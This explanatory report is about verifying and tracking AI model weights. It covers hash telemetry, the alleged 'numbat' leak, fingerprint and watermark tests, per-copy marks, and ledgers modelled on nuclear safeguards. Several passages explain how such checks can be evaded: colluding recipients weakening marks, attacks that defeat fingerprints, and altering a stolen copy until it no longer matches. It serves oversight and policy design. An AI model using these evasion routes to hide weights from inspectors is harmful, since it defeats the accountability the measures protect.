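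Hashing a trillion weights after every small update would be very slow, and sending a report each time would produce an enormous log. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* therefore proposes reporting only when the model's behaviour has changed by more than an agreed threshold. The company and its outside verifier keep a fixed set of test inputs. After each update, the company measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for those inputs have changed and adds this to a running total. When the total since the last report passes the threshold, the company sends the current hash, the total and the time, so reports become more frequent as the model changes faster.

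The paper measures behaviour because the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect, as the Qwen edit also showed. The threshold reduces the number of reports but not the amount of hashing, because each h_t depends on the previous one. A working system would probably have to link only the versions that the company reports and give up the exact record of the steps between them. The paper also proves that small enough changes can escape any record of this kind.

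Two copies of a learning model that start out identical will have different hashes as soon as they learn from different users. A ledger of copies would therefore need a separate chain for each copy, beginning from the same h_0.

### The numbat upload

Around the start of November 2026, an anonymous user, burner22, put up a Hugging Face repository called *numbat* that shows what an exact hash could and couldn't settle. The uploader claimed that the files were a checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters, taken at step 1,830,000 of a training run of about 1.96 million steps. The repository's index listed 772 shards totaling 7,720,300,817,720 bytes, but the table of files named only the first shard, and the uploader told readers to be patient while the rest uploaded.

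Nobody appears to have shown that the files came from Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), an excitedly written article on a Chinese news site, announced a leak in its headline on 3 November but said further down that the leak had not been independently verified. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim since.

The uploader's own evidence is weak. By the uploader's account, the name "numbat" had already appeared in a March leak of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a forger could have taken it from there. The uploader also pointed out that the architecture was as expected, the file sizes matched the index, and the compressed numbers decoded without errors, but a competent forger could arrange all of that with random numbers.

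The size does fit the story. In NVFP4, the format that burner22 said the files used, a weight takes up four bits plus its share of an eight-bit scaling factor for each block of 16, or four and a half bits in all:

7,720,300,817,720 bytes × 8 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights.

But size is easy to fake. Another Hugging Face repository, *leviathan 19t*, openly contains only zeros. Its declared size is almost 19 trillion parameters and 9.5 terabytes, yet its creator had to upload only a few hundred kilobytes, because Hugging Face's system transfers identical blocks of data only once. A forger who used random numbers would have to upload all the data, which would take about 17 hours for 7.72 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

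Running the model would be a better test, because random weights produce gibberish. It would also be expensive, since burner22 estimates that just holding the weights takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. And if the model produced good writing, that would show that it had been trained, but not that Anthropic had trained it.

Suppose Anthropic had registered a hash of every checkpoint in a tamper-evident log before the upload. A match between the uploaded files and an entry would be close to conclusive evidence that the files came from Anthropic's checkpoint, since nobody could have produced a matching file without having the original. One matching shard might be enough if Anthropic had hashed each shard separately and the uploader had not divided the files differently. An entry registered after the upload would not show who had the files first, because anyone could hash them once they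 were public.

Anthropic would have had to choose between logging plain hashes and logging commitments. Nobody can guess trillions of weights, so a plain hash would reveal almost nothing about the model. But it would let anyone with a stolen copy prove that the copy was genuine, which a thief would need to do to sell it. A commitment would prevent this, but the public couldn't check a suspected leak until Anthropic revealed the random number used to make the commitment, which it might prefer not to do. As a compromise, Anthropic could give the random numbers to an inspector, who could check suspected leaks and report the results to the treaty partners in confidence.

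The inspector would have learned much less from a mismatch, which would have fit a forgery and a real leak equally well. According to burner22, Anthropic's evaluation team converts checkpoints from BF16 to NVFP4 so that they run on fewer chips, and the upload was one of these smaller copies. If Anthropic had registered only the BF16 original, even a genuine NVFP4 copy would have failed to match. A genuine copy would also have failed if the uploader had changed a single weight to avoid detection, or if Anthropic had never registered that checkpoint.

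CoSAI suggests that signing protects developers from false attributions, because nobody can pass off a model as the work of a company that signs all its models. That is reasonable for official releases, where users expect a signature. Signing doesn't help with an alleged leak, because a thief has no reason to include the signature, so it would probably be missing whether the model was stolen or fake.

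Registering the evaluation copies as derivatives would have closed part of this gap. An inspector could also ask Anthropic to convert the registered BF16 checkpoint again and hash the result. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same output every time, and if Anthropic still has the checkpoint and knows which software and settings its evaluation team used. If the hashes still differed, the inspector would have to measure how close the weights were.

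## Recognising copies that have been altered

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to the original ones, whereas training from scratch starts from random numbers and ends up far away, even with the same training data. An inspector who has both sets of weights can therefore often tell that one model came from the other, although their hashes have nothing in common. Researchers call the traits that a derivative inherits "fingerprints", as distinct from "watermarks", which someone adds on purpose.

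### Comparing weights

Cosine similarity is a simple measure of how close two lists of numbers are. It is 1 when the lists are identical or proportional, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Adil and Aamir, 2026) tested it on a copy of the open model Mistral-7B that someone had compressed to roughly four bits per weight. The copy scored 0.998 against the 16-bit original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The numbat upload was supposedly a four-bit copy too. If it was genuine and Anthropic still had the 16-bit checkpoint, a comparison like this would probably have shown the match, even if nobody could repeat the conversion exactly.

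Scores in between are harder to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how widely the weights vary in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. According to Adil and Aamir, people argued about this number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

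Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replaced the score with a probability. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. These rows start out random, so unit 1 in one model has no more reason to resemble unit 1 in an independently trained model than to resemble unit 57. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 is still recognisably unit 1. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs come in the same order, using a rank correlation:

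r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared shifts) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and a shift is how many places apart two partners are. If ten units all keep their places, r is 1. If two neighbours swap places, the squared shifts add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12 ÷ 990, or about 0.99. With ten units, two independent models would line up perfectly by chance about once in 10! = 3,628,800 tries. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, such a match is practically impossible.

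Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which makes 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of such matches by chance was too small for an ordinary 64-bit number to hold. One related model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, an increase of 37.5%. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

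This version assumes nobody has tried to disguise the model. A second version, which drops that assumption, pairs up the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that must stay aligned for the model to work, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still linked a derivative to its parent after the researchers retrained any one of 32 layer components from scratch, and it works on models of different sizes. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, as they should, but there is no proof that its probabilities are exact.

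Neither version shows whether a match is a parent, a child or a sibling. If a laboratory registered a closed model built on Llama 2 in a ledger, every other Llama 2 derivative on the internet would match it. An inspector could get around this by subtracting Llama 2's weights from both models and comparing the differences. According to Adil and Aamir, the changes from separate fine-tuning runs are usually almost unrelated, though they found two sibling models whose changes had a correlation of 0.987.

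### Parents, children and mixtures

To work out which of two related models came first, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked at extreme weights, meaning those much larger or smaller than the rest. Broad early training tends to increase their number, and later specialised training tends to reduce it. Their method builds a family tree in three steps:

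1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and put models that are close together into one family.
2. Within each family, treat the model with more extreme weights as the likelier parent in any pair.
3. Choose the set of parent-child links that keeps the total distance small and has few links pointing the wrong way.

Tests of the method covered more than 500 models, mostly for recognising images. It got between 83% and 100% of the links right in four collections of 105 models each, and 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models. The user has to specify how many families there are and which kind of training each model had.

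A ledger would make altered copies easier to find. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million repositories, and comparing every pair would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons. If inspectors only wanted to find derivatives of 1,000 registered models, they would need 1,000 comparisons for each new upload. The ledger would also give a date by which each registered model existed, which is some evidence of which model came first. It isn't proof, because the owner of the other model may have built it earlier and kept it private.

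Merged models have several parents, and Horwitz and colleagues left them for later work. Adil and Aamir can often recover the recipe. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, so if a weight is 0.10 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.16 in the merged model, the mixture is 70% of the first and 30% of the second:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16

Estimating the parents' proportions from a single weight could be misleading, so the method fits them to about 500,000 sampled weights at once. For a model whose creator had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The inspector has to supply a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions. A ledger could also help with compiling this list, at least for registered parents.

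Knowing how much a derivative has changed would also be useful. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of open models and found that one measure, which compares the main directions in which each layer's weights act, falls as fine-tuning continues. A version of Llama 3.1-8B that they trained on a tenth of a small dataset scored 0.976 against the original, and one trained on the whole dataset scored 0.889. Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its base, although cruder measures put the two at 0.998 or above. Chen and colleagues also criticise older tests for confusing models from the same series with unrelated models. That matters less for tracking copies, since two sizes of a model that a company trains separately are not copies of each other.

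The weight tests hold up well against ordinary changes:

| Test | Further training | Merging or splicing | Pruning (removing weights or layers) | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Works after 750 billion more tokens | Finds parts of one model inside another | Works, and shows which layers survived | Works on the leaked Miqu model, described below |
| Horwitz and colleagues | 83% to 100% of links correct | Not covered | Accuracy drops 4% when 90% of weights are gone | Accuracy drops less than 1% when half the models are converted |
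| Chen and colleagues | Shared base still recognisable | Shared base still recognisable | Shared base still recognisable | Shared base still recognisable |
| Adil and Aamir | Correct parent in 13 of 13 cases | Recovers proportions, given the right candidates | No result for pruning; misses a model with added layers | Similarity of 0.998 at about four bits |

Most of these results come from models whose makers weren't hiding anything. Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and they don't claim their tool would catch someone who retrains a model heavily. None of the weight tests can link a distilled model to its teacher, because the two share no weights.

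### Tests that need only the model's answers

An inspector often can't get the weights because the suspect model runs on someone else's servers and is queried over the internet. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another by sending up to 3,000 random prompts to each and comparing only the next token. Unrelated models' tokens sometimes match too, so the test also measures how often the suspect's tokens match those of a set of control models. It reports a parent only if the suspect's tokens match that parent's significantly more often than those of any other model in the comparison.

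On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with four billion parameters or fewer, it found 80% to 90% of the real links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. The choice of controls mattered. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of the reported links were real in one collection and under 10% in a more varied one. Sending more prompts uncovered more derivatives, but also more pairs of models that were similar for other reasons.

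*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) recognises altered copies by the mistakes they share with the original model. The name comes from the study of old manuscripts, where scholars infer which text was copied from which by looking for inherited variants. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method picks 40 that the original model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. In one example, a derivative gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

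The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would pass as related, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because the researchers questioned some models in plain text and others in a chat format. When every model got plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best older method 81.6%. The researchers didn't test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it, and they say it shouldn't be the sole basis for an accusation.

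Another approach uses the order of a model's training data, which leaves faint traces in the text it later generates. An independently trained model should not show traces of the same order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests of this kind that give exact probabilities. The tests need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several models retrained for comparison. They also need the developer's training records, although the paper suggests that a developer could disclose only part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

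### A thousand false alarms

A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models sounds accurate. Suppose inspectors use it to look for derivatives of one registered model among 100,000 unrelated ones:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false alarms.

If there are also 100 real derivatives and the test catches 87.8% of them, it flags about 88. The inspectors now have 1,088 flagged models, and only about one in twelve is a real derivative. With 50 registered models, there are far more false alarms. If the errors were independent, an unrelated model would have a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing all 50 comparisons without a false alarm, so nearly 40,000 unrelated models would match at least one registered model.

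The same test is far more useful when investigators already have a reason for suspicion. If other evidence suggests a 50% probability that a company is running a stolen model, a positive result raises that probability to 0.878 ÷ (0.878 + 0.01), or about 99%. Output tests therefore suit investigations better than mass screening.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but nobody has measured these tests well enough to set one. The 1% figure for Stemma comes from 672 unrelated pairs, so it depends on the six or seven highest-scoring of them. Adil and Aamir had no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, which they say means "no errors at this scale". Even if those pairs were fully independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, or 2,800 false alarms in 100,000. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of unrelated pairs.

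Weight tests can produce fewer chance matches than output tests. The exact test from Zhu and colleagues gives related models such low p-values that inspectors could set a threshold of one in a billion and still detect them. At that threshold, they would expect 0.0001 chance matches among 100,000 models. Most of the remaining errors would come from shared ancestors or disguised models. A site that hosts open weights could therefore plausibly screen every upload, and inspectors could reserve output tests for models they can query but whose weights they can't examine.

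### Marks that show whose copy leaked

A fingerprint can show which model leaked, but not whose copy, because every recipient's copy has the same fingerprint. To trace a leak to a recipient, the developer has to mark each copy differently. Twenty yes-or-no marks are enough in principle to distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) copies. Developers can hide the marks in the weights as small adjustments, or in the model's behaviour, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question.

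One real but poorly documented case is Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. People noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, and that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. He also said that Mistral had trained it from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that link from the weights, with the same extremely small probability as for the other related pairs. Two unrelated models of the same size gave unremarkable values of 0.57 and 0.54.

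Mensch didn't explain how the watermark worked or say whether Mistral had used it to trace the customer. Mistral had only a handful of early customers, so it might have identified the customer by asking around. The watermark also didn't stop people from downloading the model.

Recipients can weaken per-copy marks by comparing their copies, since any difference between two copies might be a mark. If a developer has 1,000 secret questions and plants each one as a mark in a random half of the copies, two recipients will have about 250 marks in common. Even if they disable every other mark, these 250 remain, and the chance that any given innocent recipient's copy also contains all of them is one in 2²⁵⁰. But each extra colluder halves the number of shared marks on average, so ten recipients working together would share only about one (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰), which is too few to identify them.

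The developer can respond by planting many more marks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into an eight-billion-parameter model without making it noticeably worse. With a pool of that size, ten colluders would still share about 24 marks, and the chance of an innocent recipient having all 24 would be about one in 17 million.

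OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", is an attempt to build a business on such marks. Cheng, Contente and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for developers who want to release their weights and still control how people use them. In its first version, each company that hosts the model gets a copy with its own secret questions and agrees to obtain permission for every use. Checkers pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer and no permission was recorded for that use, the host has broken the agreement and the developer can penalise it. Each question is hard to reuse once the host has seen it, which is another reason to plant thousands.

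OML comes fairly close to a ledger of copies, since it ties each copy to a named holder and checks behaviour against a shared record. But it only works on hosts that let strangers use the model. If an intelligence agency ran a stolen copy on its own machines, outsiders could not ask the copy a secret question.

It is also unclear how long any of these marks last. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks became undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, and note that no standard benchmark covers combinations of these changes. The secret questions of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues survived ordinary fine-tuning, but fingerprints have a worse record against deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), a team that included some of OML's designers reported defeating ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models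 useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly warn in *Second Key Update* (2025) that people can remove or forge the marks that companies put on AI-generated text and images with fairly simple processing.

Developers of open-weight models seem to make little use of watermarks or other provenance measures. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical documents for 16 prominent open models, though a developer might have used one without disclosing it.

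A surviving mark can still implicate the wrong party, because it identifies only the marked version, and the laboratory that made that version may have kept a copy. A customer accused of a leak could blame the laboratory, and a government accused by a treaty partner certainly would. The laboratory could reduce this risk by deleting its copy after delivery, but it would struggle to prove that it had.

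### What the ledger would have to hold

The tests in this section all compare a suspect with something, and a hash gives them nothing to compare. For each registered model, the parties would need to keep some or all of the following:

- **A sample of the weights.** The fingerprints used by Adil and Aamir take up about 1.5 megabytes per model, so 10,000 of them would fit in 15 gigabytes. A fixed rule decides which weights to sample, which means that samples from different models line up.
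- **Test questions with the model's answers**, for suspects that inspectors can only question.
- **The secret marks in each copy**, with the name of the recipient.
- **The order of some of the training data**, for the tests that rely on it.
- **The original weights**, probably in the developer's own storage. The tests by Zhu and colleagues need far more than a small sample, and so may better tests that don't exist yet.

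Almost none of this data should be public. Someone who knew the test questions could train a stolen model to answer them differently, and someone who had the weight sample could keep altering a copy until it no longer matched. The log should contain only commitments, and the developer or an inspector should hold the data.

The commitments are useful because their dates can show that an accuser chose its evidence before the suspect model appeared. In the multiple-choice test, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 questions at random, and an unrelated model gave the same answer as the original on 21 of them. At that rate, the two would agree on about 1,575 of the full 3,000. A dishonest accuser that had already seen the suspect model could choose 40 questions from those 1,575 and claim a perfect match, but not if it had committed to its 40 questions before the model appeared. Commitments also prevent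 someone from making up secret marks or the order of training data afterwards.

Dates can also protect a company falsely accused of copying. A company that trained its model from scratch could log commitments to its checkpoints from the first day, when the weights were still close to random. If a rival later claimed the model as its own, the company could open those commitments and show an inspector how the model had developed. This would have been better evidence than a denial in a dispute like the one over Pangu.

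The inspectors would still need to know that the weight sample came from the same file as the registered hash. A laboratory that planned to pass on a model secretly could register the right hash with a sample from another model, and the secret copies would then look unrelated to anything in the log. An inspector could catch this by visiting the laboratory, hashing the stored weights and taking the sample again, but only if the laboratory has kept the file.

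## What the ledger would record, and whether its accounts could be balanced

Inspectors can use hashes and fingerprints to identify a model they have found. To judge whether the copy should be there, they also need a record of who made it, who sent it and who deleted the other copies. There seems to be no published standard for such a record, but nuclear inspectors have kept similar ones for decades, and researchers have built prototypes that cover parts of it.

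### One entry

Take the laboratory that sent a copy of its model to a partner company on 3 March. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Transfer (sent) |
| Transfer number | 0417 |
| Model | The root hash of the weights |
| Parent model | None, because the laboratory trained this model from scratch |
| Number of copies | 1, on an encrypted drive |
| From | The laboratory, site L2 |
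| To | The partner, site P1 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 |
| Authority | Export licence 88-203 |
| Signature | The laboratory's |

An inspector could look up the licence and check that it covers this model and this recipient. Once the partner trains its copy further, the parent field is the ledger's only link to the original. The laboratory could misstate the time, but the log's signed roots would show roughly when it submitted the entry.

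The ledger would need at least six types of event:

| Event | Who signs | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The developer | Opens an account for a new model, with one copy |
| Copy | The holder | Adds the new copies |
| Transfer | The sender and the recipient | Subtracts one from the sender's count and adds one to the recipient's |
| Derivative | Whoever made it | Opens a separate account, linked to the parent's |
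| Deletion | The holder | Subtracts the deleted copies, if there is good evidence that they are gone |
| Inspection | The inspector and the holder | None; it records how many copies the inspector found |

Sending a file over a network leaves the original in place, so the laboratory would have to record both the new copy and its transfer. If it recorded only the transfer, the ledger would show one copy fewer than the laboratory has.

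The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, uses a longer list of events. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) includes a code for losses such as accidents and theft, and another for material that turns up unexpectedly. A ledger of models would need both codes, the first for cases like a stolen drive and the second for cases like a forgotten backup. The IAEA also requires every correction to identify the entry it corrects, which suits a log in which nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

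### Why the sender and the recipient should both sign

When the ledger requires both the laboratory and the partner to sign for a transfer, neither can invent one alone. If one signature were enough, the laboratory could record a shipment to the partner and send the drive to someone else, or the partner could claim that a stolen copy came from the laboratory. The partner should hash the files before it signs, so that its receipt also confirms which model arrived. If the laboratory's entry has no matching receipt after a week, inspectors know to ask where the drive is.

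SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for nuclear material, already handles transfers in two steps. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that helped build it, the sender first records a shipment and the software marks the material as "in transit". The recipient can see the shipment but can't change anything about it until it records the receipt. The ledger doesn't name the recipient as the owner until then.

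Nuclear inspectors have found it hard to match shipments with receipts when the two sides report separately. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IAEA's software matches 95% of reports on domestic transfers but only 25% of those on international ones. Analysts match the rest by hand. A recipient may record one shipment as several batches, or several shipments as one. The two sides may also get different weights for the same drum. In one IAEA example, the sender declares 100 kilograms and the recipient measures 95.

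Records of model transfers should be easier to match, because both parties would use the same transfer number and a hash has no measurement error. The two records could still differ, for instance if the files were damaged on the way, but the parties would notice the mismatch at once.

Two signatures don't help if both parties want to hide the transfer. They can send the model and record nothing.

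### What counts as one copy

Data centres load a model's weights onto more groups of chips when demand rises and drop them when it falls. Suppose a company runs 2,000 of these temporary replicas and restarts each one twice a day. It would have to log every load and every drop:

2,000 × 2 × 2 = 8,000 entries a day.

That is almost three million entries a year, and none of them would show the model reaching anyone new. A modern log could store them easily, but inspectors couldn't check a count that changed every eleven seconds. Competitors would also want a record of how busy the company was.

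A stored copy is a better unit, meaning one complete set of the weights in one registered storage system, however many chips load from it. The parties would draw a custody boundary around the storage systems and chips that one holder controls at one site. The holder would make an entry whenever it created or deleted a stored copy or moved weights across the boundary, but it would not log traffic between storage and chips inside it.

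Some developers may already keep the lists this requires. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out security measures for developers covered by the EU's AI law. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the measures for unreleased models include a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where the developer stores the weights. That is close to an inventory of stored copies, though each developer keeps its own internal registry.

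Nuclear inspectors also draw boundaries, dividing plants into "material balance areas". It must be possible to measure everything that enters or leaves each area and to count the stock inside when necessary. A country can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, which lets inspectors account for the material without recording every detail of the process. Finland, which had four power reactors at the time, needed only 16 areas, according to the Stimson Center.

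A locked server room with one monitored connection would make a good custody boundary for a model, but a whole cloud region would not, because it has thousands of users and many links to the internet, and nobody could reliably measure which weights had left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes confining a model's weights to a few data centres, such as the one that trained it, so that verifiers could monitor all its use. This would also keep the ledger short. But it requires security that can withstand insiders and the most capable governments, which the paper says could take many years to achieve.

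The parties would have to settle some awkward cases in advance, such as an encrypted backup stored by a cloud company that can't read it. The simplest rule would probably be to count the backup as a copy, with the key's owner as its holder and the cloud company's building as its site.

### IBIS and Atlas

Two research prototypes cover part of this record, mainly the links between a model and its derivatives.

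*Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBIS, a blockchain system built to help companies show that they had licences for their training data. For each model, IBIS stores an identifier, the owner, the training datasets, the source model and any models the owner later made from it. The links run in both directions, so if a licence expires, the owner can list every model that depended on it. A ledger could use the same kind of search to find the registered descendants of a model that turned out to be dangerous.

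The researchers ran IBIS on three nodes, all on one small cloud machine. It took about 1.5 seconds to find a model's datasets and about 3 seconds to find their licences. Both times grew in proportion to the number of models in a chain, in tests of up to ten models, but did not change noticeably as the number of model owners rose from 10 to 100. That would be fast enough for a ledger of closed models, although nodes in different countries would respond more slowly.

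A licence in IBIS needs signatures from both the data owner and the model owner. One party drafts it, and it takes effect only when the other accepts. But a model's record needs only its owner's signature, so an owner who fine-tunes a model can leave the parent model out of the record.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that relies less on the owner's word. Its software hashes all the inputs and outputs of each stage of a model's development. Each stage runs in a protected part of the processor, which limits what the machine's owner can see or change. When the stage finishes, the software signs a record with a key from this protected part. The record includes hashes of the records for the inputs, so a reader can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas keeps the records in a modified version of Rekor, the public log that Sigstore uses.

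In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. But the largest test model had only about two billion parameters. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, so a trillion-parameter model would take around 500 times as long to verify. The researchers also found that AI chips did not yet support this kind of signed evidence well. They assume that whoever runs the log is honest, which rival governments would not do.

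Neither prototype records copies, holders or sites. IBIS leaves room for extra fields, so adding this information would be easy. Atlas would need a bigger change, because it makes a record when someone transforms a model. A person who copies the finished file to a drive doesn't transform it, and can make the copy without using the software.

### How nuclear accounts balance

Nuclear accountants do for uranium and plutonium roughly what a shop does at stocktaking. They start with the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

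```
MUF = (PB + X - Y) - PE
```

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, and PE is the stock actually found at the end. X is everything that increased the stock, such as deliveries and plutonium produced in a reactor. Y is everything that reduced it, such as shipments and uranium used up as fuel.

At a store of whole fuel assemblies, the stocktaking should match the records exactly, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation. Plants that process powders and liquids hardly ever get an exact match, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, so the accounts of a plant that handled a tonne of plutonium between two stocktakings could easily be off by ten kilograms without any theft.

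In this respect, models resemble fuel assemblies. A stored copy is either there or not, and its hash shows which model it is.

### Trials of shared ledgers for nuclear material

Several groups have tried putting accounts of nuclear material on a blockchain. The Stimson Center, Finland's nuclear regulator STUK and the University of New South Wales launched SLAFKA in Helsinki in March 2020. They call it the world's first blockchain prototype for safeguarding nuclear material, although two US national laboratories had described their own prototypes in reports dated October and November 2019.

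STUK had an unusual reason to be interested. Finland plans to bury its spent fuel more than 400 metres underground and to keep adding to the site for about 100 years. Inspectors won't be able to count the fuel again once it is buried, so confidence in what is down there will depend heavily on the records.

In SLAFKA, three fictional operators record transactions with one another while three fictional regulators watch, which replaces a system of separate reports. The Stimson Center expects that inspectors could see changes as operators enter them, instead of 30 to 60 days later. A regulator can also mark a batch of material as verified. The mark lapses as soon as anyone records a transaction with that batch, so inspectors can see which batches to check again. A ledger of models could copy this feature, but the mark would be less reliable, because someone who secretly copied a verified model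 would not record a transaction.

In *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum*, Pattengale and Farley (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories simulated 75,000 steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, at 11 sites. They quote Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, as saying that a missing cylinder may go unnoticed for several weeks. Their ledger easily handled about 150,000 shipments a year, or one every three and a half minutes. That is probably far more than a ledger of closed models would need to handle if it counted stored copies.

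Frazar and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, looked at what a blockchain would add. They found three benefits in matching shipments with receipts:

- Software could try to match reports as soon as the parties submitted them.
- A score for each attempted match could tell inspectors where to look first.
- Nobody could secretly alter the record of how the IAEA had matched the reports.

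Ordinary workflow software could provide the first two benefits. Only the tamper-evident record needed the new technology, and a log with witnesses could provide such a record without a blockchain.

All three trials used invented data. SLAFKA's designers did not try to make it secure, and they acknowledge that a participant running its own node could in theory approve its own invalid transactions. As the Stimson Center says, inspectors would still have to visit the sites and count.

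### Twelve copies and a secret one

Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 12 stored copies of a model. During the year it makes 5 and receives 2 from a partner. It deletes 3 and sends 1 away on an encrypted drive, keeping no duplicate of that one:

12 + 5 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 15.

Inspectors visit every declared site, find 15 copies and check their hashes. The difference is 15 − 15 = 0, and the account balances.

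Now suppose an employee had copied the model onto a drive and taken it home without recording the copy. The ledger still lists 15 copies at the laboratory, and the inspectors still find 15, because the employee removed none of them. The difference is still zero, and counting more often or more carefully wouldn't change it.

If the laboratory had 15 fuel assemblies and somebody took one, the inspectors would find 14. Uranium can't be in two places at once, so a thief always leaves a shortfall, even if measurement errors sometimes hide it. The accounts for models can reveal some problems, though:

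| What happened | Copies or assemblies in the ledger | Found at declared sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing improper | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Someone took a fuel assembly | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Someone secretly copied a model and took the copy away | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Someone stole a drive with the only copy at that site | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| The laboratory recorded a deletion but left the copy on a server | 15 | 16, if inspectors search that server | −1 |

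The accounts therefore reveal missing drives and careless deletions, but not the theft governments would worry about most, in which the thief copies the model and leaves the original in place.

Nuclear accounts can also miss material that was never recorded. In one of Heinonen's scenarios, a country brings an undeclared cylinder of uranium into a plant that the IAEA inspects. But the country first has to mine that uranium, buy it or take it from another site. An employee with access to a model can make an undeclared copy in the time it takes to write a file to a drive.

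AI developers do have one resource that can't be in two places at once, which is time on their chips. A chip that spends an hour on one job can't spend the same hour on another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that its declared work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no room for a secret training run. Ten thousand chips provide this much time in a 30-day month:

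10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7,200,000 chip-hours.

If the developer's declared jobs add up to 6,900,000 chip-hours, it still has 300,000 to explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a data centre's software could do the arithmetic by linking each signed certificate about the centre's work to the computing time that work used.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise borrows from nuclear institutions because training the most advanced models takes large, expensive and visible facilities. That argument supports tracking chips much better than it supports tracking weights. Even a perfect account of the world's chips wouldn't show who had a model, since a copy stored on a drive uses no chip time.

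### What the accounts are still good for

At each stocktaking, the laboratory could sign a declaration that it has 15 copies and knows of no others. If investigators later found a sixteenth on one of its servers, with a creation date before the declaration, they could show that the declaration was false. Without the ledger, they would have to prove that making the copy was wrong in itself, which might be difficult when laboratories routinely make copies. The laboratory could say, perhaps truthfully, that an employee had acted alone. Penalties would therefore probably have to depend on what its managers knew and how well they had controlled access.

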